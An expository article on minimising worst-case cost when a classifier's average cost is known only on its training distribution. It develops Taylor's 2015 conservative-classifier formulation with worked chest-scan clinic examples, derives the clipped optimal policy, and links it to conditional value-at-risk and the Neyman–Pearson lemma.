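# Minimising worst-case cost against an adversary bounded on the training distribution

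## The decision problem and the terms it uses

People who train a system on examples usually know how well it does on similar cases, and then want to use it on different ones. Minimising worst-case cost against an adversary bounded on the training distribution is a way of deciding how far to rely on the system in those new cases. The decision-maker knows only that the system's mistakes have a low average cost on the training cases. An imagined adversary places mistakes where they would do the most harm among the new cases, while keeping the average cost on the training cases low. The decision-maker looks for the policy with the lowest cost against this adversary. The mathematics comes from game theory and statistics. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, set out the problem in this form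 in 2015.

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier to read chest scans. An audit on the hospital's own patients found that the classifier's mistakes cost at most 1 unit per scan on average, counting everything from a needless second appointment to a missed tumour. A clinic now wants to use the classifier, but it sees far more children than the hospital did, and more adults with metal implants. For any scan, the clinic can ask a radiologist instead, at a cost of 10 units. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat all scans of one kind as the same case.

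| Kind of scan | Share at the hospital | Share at the clinic | Clinic share ÷ hospital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no implant | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Adult, implant | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| Child | 5% | 30% | 6 |

### What the decision-maker knows and chooses

The hospital's mix of scans is the training distribution, p_train, which is the distribution of cases on which the decision-maker knows the system's average cost. The clinic's mix is the test distribution, p_test, which is the distribution of cases on which the decision-maker must now act. (In machine learning, a "test set" often means held-back examples from the same source as the training data. Here the sources differ, which makes the problem difficult.) The clinic has to forecast p_test before it sees the cases, and the basic problem assumes this forecast is correct.

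The last column of the table is the density ratio, w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x), which measures how common a case x is at test time relative to training. For example, a child's scan is six times as common at the clinic as it was in the audit.

The cost function c(x) is the expected cost of relying on the system for case x. It is an expectation because two patients with identical scans may have different illnesses. The decision-maker does not know c, only that it is never negative and that its average under the training distribution is at most ε, the training budget. Taylor's original formulation sets ε to 1, as the example does. This is just as general, because dividing every cost by ε rescales any budget to 1.

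The audited average limits the adversary only because c is never negative. If c could be negative, the adversary could offset a very large cost on children's scans with a very large negative cost on adults' scans, keeping the average low.

Asking the radiologist is abstaining, at a fixed and known cost k, here 10. (Taylor's word was "aborting".) The decision-maker's policy is a use probability π(x) for each case: the probability with which the policy relies on the system for x. A policy may set it to 0, to 1 or to anything between. For a given cost function, the policy's expected cost per case is E_test[π(x)c(x) + (1 − π(x))k], where E_test is the average over the test distribution. The adversary picks the allowed cost function that makes this largest, and the result is the policy's worst-case expected cost. The decision-maker wants the policy for which it is smallest:

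min over π of max over c of E_test[π(x)c(x) + (1 − π(x))k], where c(x) ≥ 0 and E_train[c(x)] ≤ ε.

Two policies at the clinic show how the expression behaves. If the clinic always asks the radiologist, its cost is 10 per scan, and the adversary can't change that. If it always relies on the classifier, the adversary does best by putting all the cost on children. Children made up 5% of the audit, so a cost of 20 per child's scan keeps the audit average at 1. They are 30% of the clinic's patients, so the clinic's average cost is 6 per scan. In general, if a policy always relies on the system, each unit of the adversary's budget placed on case x adds w(x) units of cost at test time, which is why the density ratio appears so often.

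*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on turning uncertain predictions into decisions, describes the same two extremes. A decision-maker can be safe by ignoring the predictions, which makes them useless, or can maximise expected gain and accept bad outcomes with significant probability. The clinic also has options in between. For example, it might use the classifier for adults and send the children's scans to the radiologist, at 3 units per scan on average. The adversary then targets adults with implants and adds another 2, for a total of 5.

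### Why the known quantity is an average

Statistical learning theory supplies knowledge of a system in the form of an average over training cases. A learning algorithm searches a set of candidate rules and keeps one that did well on a sample. A rule can do well on a sample by luck, and this becomes more likely as the algorithm tries more rules. Uniform convergence is the property that bounds the effect of this luck for all the candidates at once.

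The simplest version covers H candidate rules, n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's average loss on the sample is within √(ln(2H/δ)/(2n)) of its true average loss. For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ of 1%, this margin is about 0.03. Infinite sets of rules need a measure of size other than a count, such as Rademacher complexity (roughly, how well the candidates can fit random noise), but the result has the same form. The average loss on the sample plus the margin can serve as a training budget for whichever rule the algorithm kept.

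The "true average" in that result is an average over the distribution that produced the sample, and the proof covers no other distribution. A low average also doesn't show how the cost is spread across scans. An average cost of 1 could mean a cost of 1 on every scan, or a cost of 100 on one scan in a hundred and 0 on the rest. In the second case, if the scans with a cost of 100 become one in three, the clinic's average cost rises to about 33, even though the audit was correct about the original distribution.

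Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the danger with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks from a cloudy one, so it had learned to sort by brightness. The paper adds a similar story that Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told about his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to identify bugs on microscope slides from the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were made.

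Pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud have training probability zero. If any appear in the test distribution, their density ratio is infinite, and the adversary can assign them any cost without using any of the budget.

We still have to treat c as unknown, because the classifier's own confidence is not a reliable sign of danger. Taylor and colleagues point out that neural networks are notoriously overconfident, and so fail to signal the cases where they should be unsure. Other branches of learning theory do not remove the problem either. In online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, there are bounds on total error that hold even if the cases follow no fixed distribution. For some sets of rules, the number of excess errors over T rounds grows only like √T. But such a bound does not restrict when the errors happen, so one of them may fall on the single decision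 that mattered.

### What has to stay the same

The objective uses the same function c in both averages. This is the covariate-shift assumption, under which the mix of cases may change between training and test, but the expected cost of relying on the system for a given case stays the same. A child's scan at the clinic must be as risky for the classifier as the same scan would have been at the hospital. Without this assumption, the audit would have no bearing on the clinic. If the assumption holds and every test case had some chance of appearing in training, then E_test[c(x)] = E_train[w(x)c(x)], so the two averages differ only because of the density ratio w(x).

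The assumption can fail. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning that the classifier is in use and disguising their tanks to look American. The same picture that nearly always showed an American tank before may now show a Soviet one. The cost of trusting the classifier on that picture has gone up, so the old budget no longer describes the new costs. Spammers routinely do this when they rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

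A fuller description of each case can help, because two scans that look alike may differ in something recorded elsewhere, such as the machine that took them. But if the description includes the date, every new case differs from every training case, so all the density ratios become infinite and the policy abstains on everything. So x has to include whatever affects the cost and leave out what merely identifies the case as new, and the mathematics does not determine which details are which.

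### The adversary and the game

The decision-maker and the adversary are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The decision-maker chooses π to minimise the expected cost, and the adversary chooses c to maximise it. A policy is pure if it sets every use probability to 0 or 1, and mixed if it sets at least one strictly between them. In this game, a mixed policy can have a lower worst-case cost than any pure one. The best of the clinic's eight pure policies sends only the children's scans to the radiologist and has a worst-case cost of 5. If the clinic instead relies on the classifier for every adult and for a random third of the children, the radiologist costs an average of 2 per scan. The adversary can add 2 by spending the budget on either children or adults with implants, and no mixture of the two adds more, so the worst-case cost is 4.

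No policy can guarantee an average cost below 4, and we can prove this with one cost function. Let relying on the classifier cost nothing for adults without implants, 10/3 for adults with implants and 10 for children. The training average is exactly 1, so the adversary may choose this function. The clinic's best reply is to use the classifier for all adults, which contributes 1 to the average cost per scan. Children cost 10 each whether or not the clinic uses the classifier, so they add 3 and bring the average to 4 again.

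The two numbers agree by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928. Moving second is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, so the lowest cost the decision-maker can guarantee when the adversary replies to π is at least as high as the highest cost the adversary can force when the decision-maker replies to c. The two are equal here because there are finitely many kinds of case, each with some training probability, and the expected cost is linear in π for a fixed c and linear in c for a fixed π. The adversary does not need to randomise, because the average of two allowed cost functions is also allowed. The theorem is useful in practice as a check, because a policy that guarantees some cost and a cost function that forces the same cost must both be optimal.

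None of this requires anyone to wish the clinic harm. The adversary stands for what the decision-maker does not know. Taylor took this view in *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, a post of April 2015, which treats the minimax rule as a response to Knightian uncertainty: uncertainty to which the decision-maker attaches no probabilities. Decision theorists often call the imagined opponent Nature. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made an axiomatic study of the various criteria for playing against it, of which minimax is one. (The statistician Abraham Wald had brought the idea from game theory into the theory of decisions.)

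An example in Taylor's post shows how the rule combines known chances with unknown facts. An AI does not know which of two utility functions is right. The first option is worth 5 under one function and 0 under the other, the second has these values reversed, and the third is a compromise worth 3 under both. With no further information, the compromise is the minimax choice. If the AI will first see a signal that points to the right function 75% of the time, the minimax choice is to follow the signal, because that is worth 3.75 in expectation whichever function is right. The scan problem has the same structure. The clinic averages over which patient comes next, because it has a forecast for that, and assumes the worst about c, for which it has only a budget.

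The budget keeps the rule from being useless. Taylor noted that if the set of possible utility functions includes a function and its exact opposite, the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. An adversary with no training budget would have the same effect on the clinic, because it could assign any cost to relying on the classifier. The guarantee covers every cost function that the audit allows but no others, so it may not hold against a real opponent, such as the army with the disguised tanks, which might exceed the budget.

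### Taylor's posts of 2015

The problem took shape over three posts. In the first, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor asked how a system given only good examples of a concept could make new instances while avoiding strange edge cases. The post is dated 28 April 2015 on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for the forum LessWrong. Its example is a system that builds burritos atom by atom. The system learns a distribution over burritos from the examples, and would be fairly safe if it sampled from that distribution. But suppose the factory can print only some burritos. Restricting the distribution to the printable ones could concentrate all the probability on burritos that were almost impossible under the original distribution, and these might all contain hostile nanomachines.

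Taylor's remedy was to measure, in bits, the largest factor by which the new distribution exceeds the learned one at any point. If the factor is 1,000, or about 10 bits, no non-negative cost function can make the new distribution more than 1,000 times as costly on average as the learned one. This factor is the density ratio, except that here the system chooses what to make instead of being given cases. Taylor thought a one-in-a-million burrito unlikely to be dangerous. The bound alone does not establish this, since a millionfold increase in expected cost is harmless only if ordinary burritos have a tiny expected cost. Taylor also concedes that the system might end up paralysed, because any new way of making burritos, however harmless, produces burritos that the old ways almost never did.

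The second post moved from burritos to actions in general. Taylor asked how to maximise expected utility when, under every possible cost function, an agent's expected cost must be at most a fixed multiple of the expected cost of sampling from a trusted distribution over actions. The answer was the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fraction of that distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper on the subject that November, an agent that picks at random from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution. One open question at the end of Taylor's post was whether the same constraint could produce a classifier that declines to judge unfamiliar cases. For example, a classifier trained on smiling and frowning humans should refuse to judge a molecular smiley face.

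*Conservative classifiers*, which GreaterWrong (2015) dates to 2 October, took up that question and added a stream of cases that the system does not choose and a person it can ask at a fixed cost, both of which the earlier posts lacked. Taylor had in mind a system that learns moral judgments from ordinary moral problems and then has to judge whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces. The problem is to decide when the system should answer and when it should pass the question to the person. Taylor's optimal policy always relies on the system up to a certain density ratio, and relies on it with steadily falling probability beyond that.

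## The optimal rule for using a classifier

Taylor's optimal policy has a short formula. For a case x with density ratio w(x), the policy relies on the system with probability

π(x) = min{1, d/w(x)},

where the multiplier d is one number that applies to every case. If w(x) is twice d, for example, the policy relies on the system half the time, and if w(x) is ten times d, a tenth of the time. Taylor proved that the best policy has this shape, and left d as the solution to a minimisation. That minimisation has a simple answer, which follows from Taylor's formula although the post stops short of it. The answer also shows how the adversary should play.

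As a second example, suppose the clinic buys its classifier from another hospital, whose audit also found an average cost of at most 1 per scan. This hospital sees more adults with implants than the first did. The clinic has also found a cheaper radiologist, who charges 5 units per scan. So ε = 1 and k = 5.

| Kind of scan | Share at the second hospital | Share at the clinic | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
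| Adult, no implant | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Adult, implant | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Child | 5% | 30% | 6 |

### From a budget to a limit on each case

A policy's worst-case expected cost is a sum of two amounts. The clinic pays the radiologist k·E_test[1 − π(x)] on average, and the adversary has no influence on this. The rest is the worst-case use cost, the most that the adversary can add through the classifier's mistakes:

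max over c of E_test[π(x)c(x)], where c(x) ≥ 0 and E_train[c(x)] ≤ ε.

Assume for now that every kind of case at the clinic had some chance of appearing in training. Then E_test[π(x)c(x)] equals E_train[π(x)w(x)c(x)]. Each unit of training budget placed on case x adds π(x)w(x) units of cost at test time, so the adversary should put the whole budget on the case where π(x)w(x) is largest. The worst-case use cost is therefore ε times the largest value of π(x)w(x).

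To check this, let M be the largest value of π(x)w(x). For any allowed cost function, E_train[π(x)w(x)c(x)] is at most M·E_train[c(x)], which is at most Mε. The adversary reaches Mε by choosing a case x* where π(x*)w(x*) = M, setting the cost of x* to ε/p_train(x*), and setting every other cost to zero.

It follows that the worst-case use cost is at most dε exactly when

π(x)w(x) ≤ d for every x.

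Taylor derived this for ε = 1, where the bound on the use cost is d. The condition on the left covers the infinitely many cost functions the audit allows, whereas the one on the right is a single inequality per case. Taylor's bound for burritos uses the same argument, with the distribution of new burritos in place of π(x)p_test(x).

### The best policy for a given limit

For a fixed d, the only cost left to reduce is the radiologist's fees, which fall whenever any π(x) rises. The limit applies to each case separately, so relying on the classifier more for children does not force the clinic to rely on it less for adults. The clinic should therefore make every use probability π(x) as large as possible. Since π(x) cannot exceed 1 or d/w(x), the best choice is π(x) = min{1, d/w(x)}.

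No policy of another shape can do better than a clipped rule. Take any policy π, and let d be the largest value of π(x)w(x). The clipped rule with this d relies on the system at least as often in every case, and its worst-case use cost is no higher. So the clinic only has to search for one number, d, however many kinds of scan it sees.

Putting the clipped rule into the cost gives Taylor's expression:

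F(d) = k·E_test[max(0, 1 − d/w(x))] + dε.

If d is above every density ratio, F(d) overstates the cost, because the policy already relies on the system every time and raising d further doesn't change the policy. This never affects the choice of d, since F only increases in that range. The following are the clinic's costs at a few values of d, with use probabilities for adults without implants, adults with implants and children, in that order.

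| d | Use probabilities | Radiologist's fees | Worst-case use cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.57 | 1, 0.48, 0.10 | 2.14 | 0.57 | 2.71 |
| 1.2 | 1, 1, 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.33 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

### Finding d

Since p_test(x)(1 − d/w(x)) equals p_train(x)(w(x) − d), we can write the same expression as an average over the training distribution:

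F(d) = k·E_train[max(0, w(x) − d)] + dε.

If the clinic raises d by a small amount, the worst-case use cost rises by ε times that amount. The radiologist's fees fall by k times that amount, multiplied by the share of training cases with density ratios above d, because only those cases were still going to the radiologist. Raising d therefore lowers the total cost as long as that share is more than ε/k, so the optimal d is the point where the share equals ε/k.

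With only three kinds of scan, no value of d leaves exactly ε/k of the training mass above it. Instead, d is the density ratio for which the training mass strictly above d is at most ε/k and the training mass at or above d is at least ε/k. Here ε/k is 20%. Children make up 5% of the second hospital's scans, and children and adults with implants together make up 30%, so d is the density ratio for adults with implants, which is 1.2.

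The clinic therefore relies on the classifier for all adults and for one child in five. The radiologist reads the other 80% of the children's scans, which are 24% of all the clinic's scans, and this adds 1.2 to the average cost per scan. The adversary can add another 1.2 in either of two ways. It can make each scan of an adult with an implant cost 4, which uses the whole training budget and adds 4 × 0.3 at the clinic, or it can make each child's scan cost 20, which adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.2. Either way, the total is 2.4. Spending the budget on adults without implants would add only 0.57.

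If the clinic always relied on the classifier, its cost could reach 6, and if it never did, its cost would be 5. The best pure policy sends every child's scan to the radiologist, at a cost of 1.5. The adversary can then add 1.2 through adults with implants, which makes the worst-case cost 2.7. Mixing lowers the worst-case cost here too.

### The adversary's best cost function

As in the first example, one cost function is enough to prove that no policy guarantees less than 2.4. If the clinic knew c, it would rely on the classifier wherever c(x) is below k and ask the radiologist elsewhere, so its cost for case x would be the smaller of c(x) and k. An adversary who has to choose c first therefore gains nothing by setting a cost above k.

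When every cost is capped at k, the adversary does best by assigning cost k to the most over-represented cases, starting with the highest density ratio and working down until it has used up its budget of ε. This happens when these cases make up a share ε/k of the training distribution. A kind of case that falls partly within this share gets a proportionate cost between 0 and k, and cases entirely outside it get zero.

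In the example, the adversary assigns cost to children's scans first. A cost of 5 on 5% of the hospital's scans uses 0.25 of the budget. Spreading the remaining 0.75 over the 25% of scans that show adults with implants gives each of those scans a cost of 3. Nothing is left for adults without implants, so c = (0, 3, 5). The clinic's best reply is to rely on the classifier for all adults. For children, either choice is equally good because both have a cost of 5. The clinic's average cost is then 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.4. This equals the guarantee, so both the policy and the cost function are optimal. Game theorists call this number the value of the game.

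The cost of 5 per child is lower than the 20 an adversary would choose against a clinic that always used the classifier. But if the cost were 20 for children and zero for everyone else, the clinic could send all the children to the radiologist and incur a cost of only 1.5. The costs (0, 3, 5) are harder to avoid because they leave the clinic no low-cost option.

The same solution comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces a constraint with a price. Charge the adversary d for each unit of budget, and let it choose any costs between 0 and k. It then maximises

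E_test[c(x)] − d(E_train[c(x)] − ε) = E_train[(w(x) − d)c(x)] + dε.

The maximum is reached when c(x) = k wherever w(x) is above d and c(x) = 0 wherever it is below. It equals k·E_train[max(0, w(x) − d)] + dε, which is F(d) again. So d is both the limit on the policy and the Lagrange multiplier on the training budget, the rate at which the value rises with the budget. If a better audit showed that the classifier's average cost was at most 0.9, the clinic's guaranteed cost would fall by 1.2 × 0.1, from 2.4 to 2.28. If the radiologist raised the fee from 5 to 6, the guaranteed cost would rise by 0.24, the share of scans that the clinic sends to the radiologist. Both calculations hold as long as the change is small enough to leave d at 1.2.

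### The value as a conditional value-at-risk

Financial analysts use two measures of how badly an investment might turn out. The value-at-risk of a portfolio at level 95% is the smallest amount that its loss has a 95% chance of not exceeding. The conditional value-at-risk at the same level is, roughly, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. Its other names include expected shortfall and superquantile.

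Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to compute both at once. For a random loss L and a level β, the conditional value-at-risk is the minimum over a of

a + E[max(0, L − a)]/(1 − β),

and the value-at-risk is a value of a that attains this minimum. Now take Taylor's expression and divide it by the training budget:

F(d)/ε = d + (k/ε)·E_train[max(0, w(x) − d)].

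This is the same formula, with the density ratio w as the loss, d in place of a, and ε/k in place of 1 − β. So the value of the game is ε times the conditional value-at-risk of w at level 1 − ε/k, and d is the value-at-risk at that level. The classifier's costs do not appear, because nobody knows them. The loss here is instead how over-represented a randomly drawn training case will be at the clinic.

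For the clinic, the level is 80% and the value is the average density ratio in the top 20% of the second hospital's scans. Children's scans make up 5 of these 20 percentage points and have a ratio of 6. Scans of adults with implants make up the other 15 and have a ratio of 1.2. The average is (0.05 × 6 + 0.15 × 1.2)/0.2 = 2.4.

Splitting the adults with implants in this way matters because the clinic's density ratio takes only three values, so its distribution consists entirely of jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps, which let them define the conditional value-at-risk as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the value-at-risk. For the clinic, the average ratio is 2 among scans with a ratio of at least 1.2, and 6 among scans with a ratio above 1.2. Neither average is correct. Royset's (2022) survey of such measures, *Risk-Adaptive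 Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, notes that this discrepancy sometimes causes confusion. It gives the general definition, which includes only enough of the borderline outcome to bring the tail to its specified probability.

To estimate the formula's value from a sample, one can replace the expectation with an average over randomly generated outcomes, as Rockafellar and Uryasev do. Suppose the hospital's audit covered 1,000 scans chosen at random, and the clinic could work out the density ratio of each. It could then average the 200 largest ratios. With ε = 1, that average estimates the guaranteed cost, and the smallest of the 200 ratios estimates d.

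Royset also describes two imaginary decision-makers who always agree. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes risk, so he judges a loss by its conditional value-at-risk. Ms. Ambiguous cares only about the average loss but distrusts the probabilities, so she computes the average under the worst distribution she can make by multiplying each probability by a factor between 0 and 1/(1 − β) while keeping the total at 1. In the clinic's problem the largest permitted factor is k/ε = 5, and the adversary's costs (0, 3, 5) are the factors Ms. Ambiguous would choose. These factors change the hospital's mix from 70%, 25% and 5% to 0%, 75% and 25%, and the average density ratio under the new mix is again 2.4.

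### The value as the power of a test

A statistical test can be used to decide whether a scan came from the second hospital or the clinic. The test is a function φ(x) that gives the probability of answering "clinic" on seeing scan x. *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses* (Dudley, 2003), a chapter of MIT lecture notes, defines the size and power of such a test. Its size is the probability of answering "clinic" when the scan came from the hospital, E_train[φ(x)]. Its power is the probability of answering "clinic" when the scan came from the clinic, E_test[φ(x)]. A good test has a small size and a large power.

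Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 which test of a given size has the most power, a result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This test returns "clinic" if the density ratio is above a threshold and "hospital" if it is below. At the threshold, it returns "clinic" with whatever probability brings the size to the required level.

The adversary's problem is equivalent to finding the most powerful test of a given size. We can write the cost function as c(x) = kφ(x), where φ lies between 0 and 1 because the adversary has no reason to set a cost above k. The training budget requires that E_train[φ(x)] be at most ε/k, which limits the size of the test φ. The adversary's gain is k·E_test[φ(x)], which is k times the test's power. The value of the game is therefore k times the power of the best test of size ε/k.

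We can apply Dudley's recipe for the threshold and the tie probability to the clinic. The size is 0.2. Answering "clinic" for every child uses 0.05 of it, and also answering "clinic" for every adult with an implant would bring the total to 0.30, so the threshold is 1.2. The tie probability is (0.2 − 0.05)/0.25 = 0.6. The test catches all the clinic's children and 60% of its adults with implants, so its power is 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48, and 5 × 0.48 = 2.4.

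To prove the lemma, let φ be the threshold test, d its threshold, and φ′ any other test of the same size. Where w(x) is above d, φ(x) is 1, so it is at least φ′(x). Where w(x) is below d, φ(x) is 0, so it is at most φ′(x). The product (φ(x) − φ′(x))(w(x) − d) is therefore never negative in these two cases, and it is zero where w(x) equals d. Averaging the product over the training distribution shows that the power of φ minus the power of φ′ is at least d times the difference between their sizes. Their sizes are equal, so φ′ has no more power than φ.

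Maximising the power and computing the conditional value-at-risk are the same problem. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions (2022)* defines the conditional value-at-risk, multiplied by the share of outcomes in the tail, as the largest possible average of the loss times a function R, where R lies between 0 and 1 and its average equals the share in the tail. If the loss is the density ratio w(x) and R is φ, the average being maximised is E_train[w(x)φ(x)], which equals the power, E_test[φ(x)].

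The best test describes the adversary's costs and differs from the clinic's policy. For children, the test always answers "clinic", while the policy uses the classifier a fifth of the time. For adults with implants, the test randomises, while the policy always uses the classifier. Dudley remarks that experimenters very rarely use randomised tests, because they do not want a result to depend on an unrelated random number. The adversary in the game does not have to draw a random number, because a tie probability of 0.6 only means that a scan costs 3 instead of 5.

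The clinic can use this description to judge roughly when a good guarantee is possible. The value is close to ε if no test can tell the clinic's scans from the hospital's very well. It is close to k if some test can tell them apart almost perfectly while rarely mistaking a hospital scan for a clinic one.

### Bounds from a single number

Taylor's expression has a meaning here even for values of d that are not optimal. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, study the whole curve of best possible error rates. In the terms of this problem, one of their results implies that for every d ≥ 0, any test satisfies

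power ≤ d × size + Σ max(0, p_test(x) − d·p_train(x)).

Statisticians call the sum a hockey-stick divergence, after the shape of the graph of max(0, t − d). For each d, plotting the right-hand side against the size gives a straight line, and Mullhaupt and Peng show that each line touches the curve of best power. If we set the size to ε/k and multiply by k, the right-hand side becomes F(d). Every clipped rule therefore corresponds to one of these lines, and the optimal d is the one whose line touches the curve at size ε/k.

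Setting d = 1 gives a bound that is easy to remember. The hockey-stick divergence becomes the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The guaranteed cost is at most ε plus k times this distance. For the clinic the distance is 0.30, so the bound is 1 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.5, only 0.1 above the optimum. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves a bound of the same form for classifiers that learn from finite data.

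Other measures of difference also limit the power, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the density ratio averaged over the test distribution. For the clinic it is about 0.37. By Pinsker's inequality, the power is then at most 0.63, so the clinic's guaranteed cost is at most 3.15. Mullhaupt and Peng's sharper inequality lowers these limits to 0.59 and 2.96. Since the radiologist alone costs 5, knowing the divergence is enough to show that the classifier is worth having. But the clinic still needs each scan's density ratio to carry out the optimal policy.

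### How the rule behaves at the extremes

The clinic's best policy changes with the radiologist's fee, but only at a few points.

| Fee k | d | Use probabilities | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | k |
| 1 to 3.33 | 0.57 | 1, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.57 + 0.43k |
| 3.33 to 20 | 1.2 | 1, 1, 0.2 | 1.2 + 0.24k |
| Above 20 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |

If the fee is no larger than the training budget ε, the clinic should always ask the radiologist, because the adversary could make every scan cost ε, and relying on the classifier would then never be cheaper than asking. Once the fee reaches 20, the clinic should always use the classifier. At that fee, ε/k has fallen to 5%, the share of children in the hospital's scans, so the adversary's budget can no longer raise the cost of every child's scan above the fee. In general, always relying on the classifier is optimal once k is at least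 ε divided by the training probability of the most over-represented cases, provided that training could have produced every test case.

At the points where the optimal policy changes, a range of policies are equally good. With a fee of exactly 20, any d from 1.2 to 6 guarantees a cost of 6, so the clinic could use the classifier for a fifth of the children or for all of them. Royset likewise notes that the minimisation for the conditional value-at-risk has several solutions if the distribution has a gap at the relevant level.

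If the test and training distributions are identical, the audit applies directly. Every density ratio is 1, so as long as k is above ε, d is also 1 and the policy always relies on the system, at a worst-case cost of ε. Hypothesis testing gives the same result. No test can do better than guessing which distribution a scan came from, so the best power equals the size, ε/k, and the worst-case cost is k × ε/k = ε.

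If the two distributions have no cases in common, the policy must always abstain, and the value is k. Every test case is then like the Soviet tanks under cloud, and relying on the system for such a case with any positive probability makes the worst-case cost unlimited. Correspondingly, the best test always answers "clinic" for these cases, which adds to its power without adding to its size.

When only some of the test cases are impossible under training, let s be their share of the test distribution. The policy abstains on them, at a cost of ks, and applies the clipped rule to the rest. The value becomes

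ks + ε × (conditional value-at-risk of w at level 1 − ε/k).

The power already includes these cases, so its formula needs no correction. Suppose 10% of the clinic's scans come from a new machine that the hospital never had, and the other 90% keep the old proportions. All finite density ratios shrink by a tenth, so d falls from 1.2 to 1.08, and the use probabilities for the familiar scans stay at 1, 1 and 0.2. The guaranteed cost is 5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.66.

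The rule also applies when cases don't fall into a short list of kinds. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) states the Neyman–Pearson lemma for any two probability distributions, including continuous ones. In an example from Dudley's notes, x can be any real number, the training distribution is a bell curve centred on 0, and the test distribution is a bell curve centred on 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The density ratio is e^(25(x − 0.5)), so it equals 1 at the midpoint and grows very quickly above it. Dudley calculates that a test with its threshold at the midpoint has a size of 0.0062 and a power of 0.9938.

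If we read this as a problem about relying on a system, the fee for asking is about 161 times the training budget. Every test case could have appeared in training, so no density ratio is infinite. Yet even though the system's average cost in training was low, the best policy relies on it for only about 1.2% of cases. The value is 99.38% of the fee, so the guarantee is barely better than that of always asking.

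The guarantee is poor when the two curves are easy to tell apart, even if the distance between them is small. Mullhaupt and Peng point out that the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, does not determine how well a test can separate them. If we make two bell curves narrower while keeping their centres fixed, they become easier to tell apart, but the Wasserstein distance stays the same. If we make them wider, they become almost indistinguishable. A tiny but consistent difference in brightness between the clinic's scanner and the hospital's could therefore push the guaranteed cost close to k, even if no radiologist could see it and it had no effect on the classifier's mistakes. The audit limits only the average, so the adversary may assign entirely different costs to two scans that look alike.

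## Randomising, committing in advance, and whether to guard against the worst case

Taylor's optimal policy has some probability of relying on the system in every case that training could have produced, however rare. Taylor found this somewhat worrying and suspected a flaw in the approach. It seems odd to toss a coin over an unusual scan when a radiologist is available. The coin toss lowers the worst-case expected cost, but only if the adversary can't predict the result and the clinic commits to the policy before it sees the scan. A more basic doubt is whether the clinic should plan for the worst case at all.

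### Why a coin toss helps

In the example with the second hospital's audit and a fee of 5, the best pure policy sends every child's scan to the radiologist and guarantees a cost of at most 2.7. The optimal policy uses the classifier for one child in five and guarantees at most 2.4. We can think of the optimal policy as a random choice between two pure policies, using the classifier for everyone with probability 0.2 and sending every child's scan to the radiologist with probability 0.8. The table gives the clinic's average cost per scan under the two cost functions that are worst for it.

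| Clinic's policy | If adults with implants cost 4 each | If children cost 20 each | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for everyone | 1.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Radiologist for all children | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Draw between the two | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The two pure policies are vulnerable to different cost functions, and the adversary has to pick one cost function before the draw. If the adversary could see the result of the draw first, the clinic's average cost would be 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2.7 = 3.36. No draw could help against such an adversary, because an average of worst cases is never lower than the smallest of them.

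The adversary can know everything about the policy except how the coin will land. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, pointed out that if a game has a value and both players use minimax strategies, neither gains by learning the other's strategy. So the clinic could publish its policy, including the probability of 0.2, and still guarantee 2.4. The coin is also safe with ordinary patients, since the classifier's weaknesses don't depend on a random number the clinic draws later. But a fraudster who could resubmit a forged scan until the draw selected the classifier would defeat the policy.

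A clinic that does not want to randomise could instead use a fixed rule, such as using the classifier for children whose record number ends in 0 or 1. This also covers a fifth of the children, but the guarantee is much worse. The record number is now part of the case, so the adversary can put the whole budget on the children whose scans the classifier will read. They are 1% of the audit, so each of their scans could cost 100. They are 6% of the clinic's patients, so the mistakes could add 6 to the average cost, and the fees for the other children bring the total to 7.2. The fixed rule is as good as the coin only if the clinic knows that the cost of a scan is unrelated to the record number.

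Randomising has no such value for a decision-maker who trusts a single probability distribution. Savage (1972) gives a one-line proof in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954: the expected value of choosing at random among several acts is a weighted average of their expected values, and an average can't exceed all its terms. If the clinic knew that the costs were (0, 3, 5), for example, it could use the classifier for any fraction of the children without changing its expected cost.

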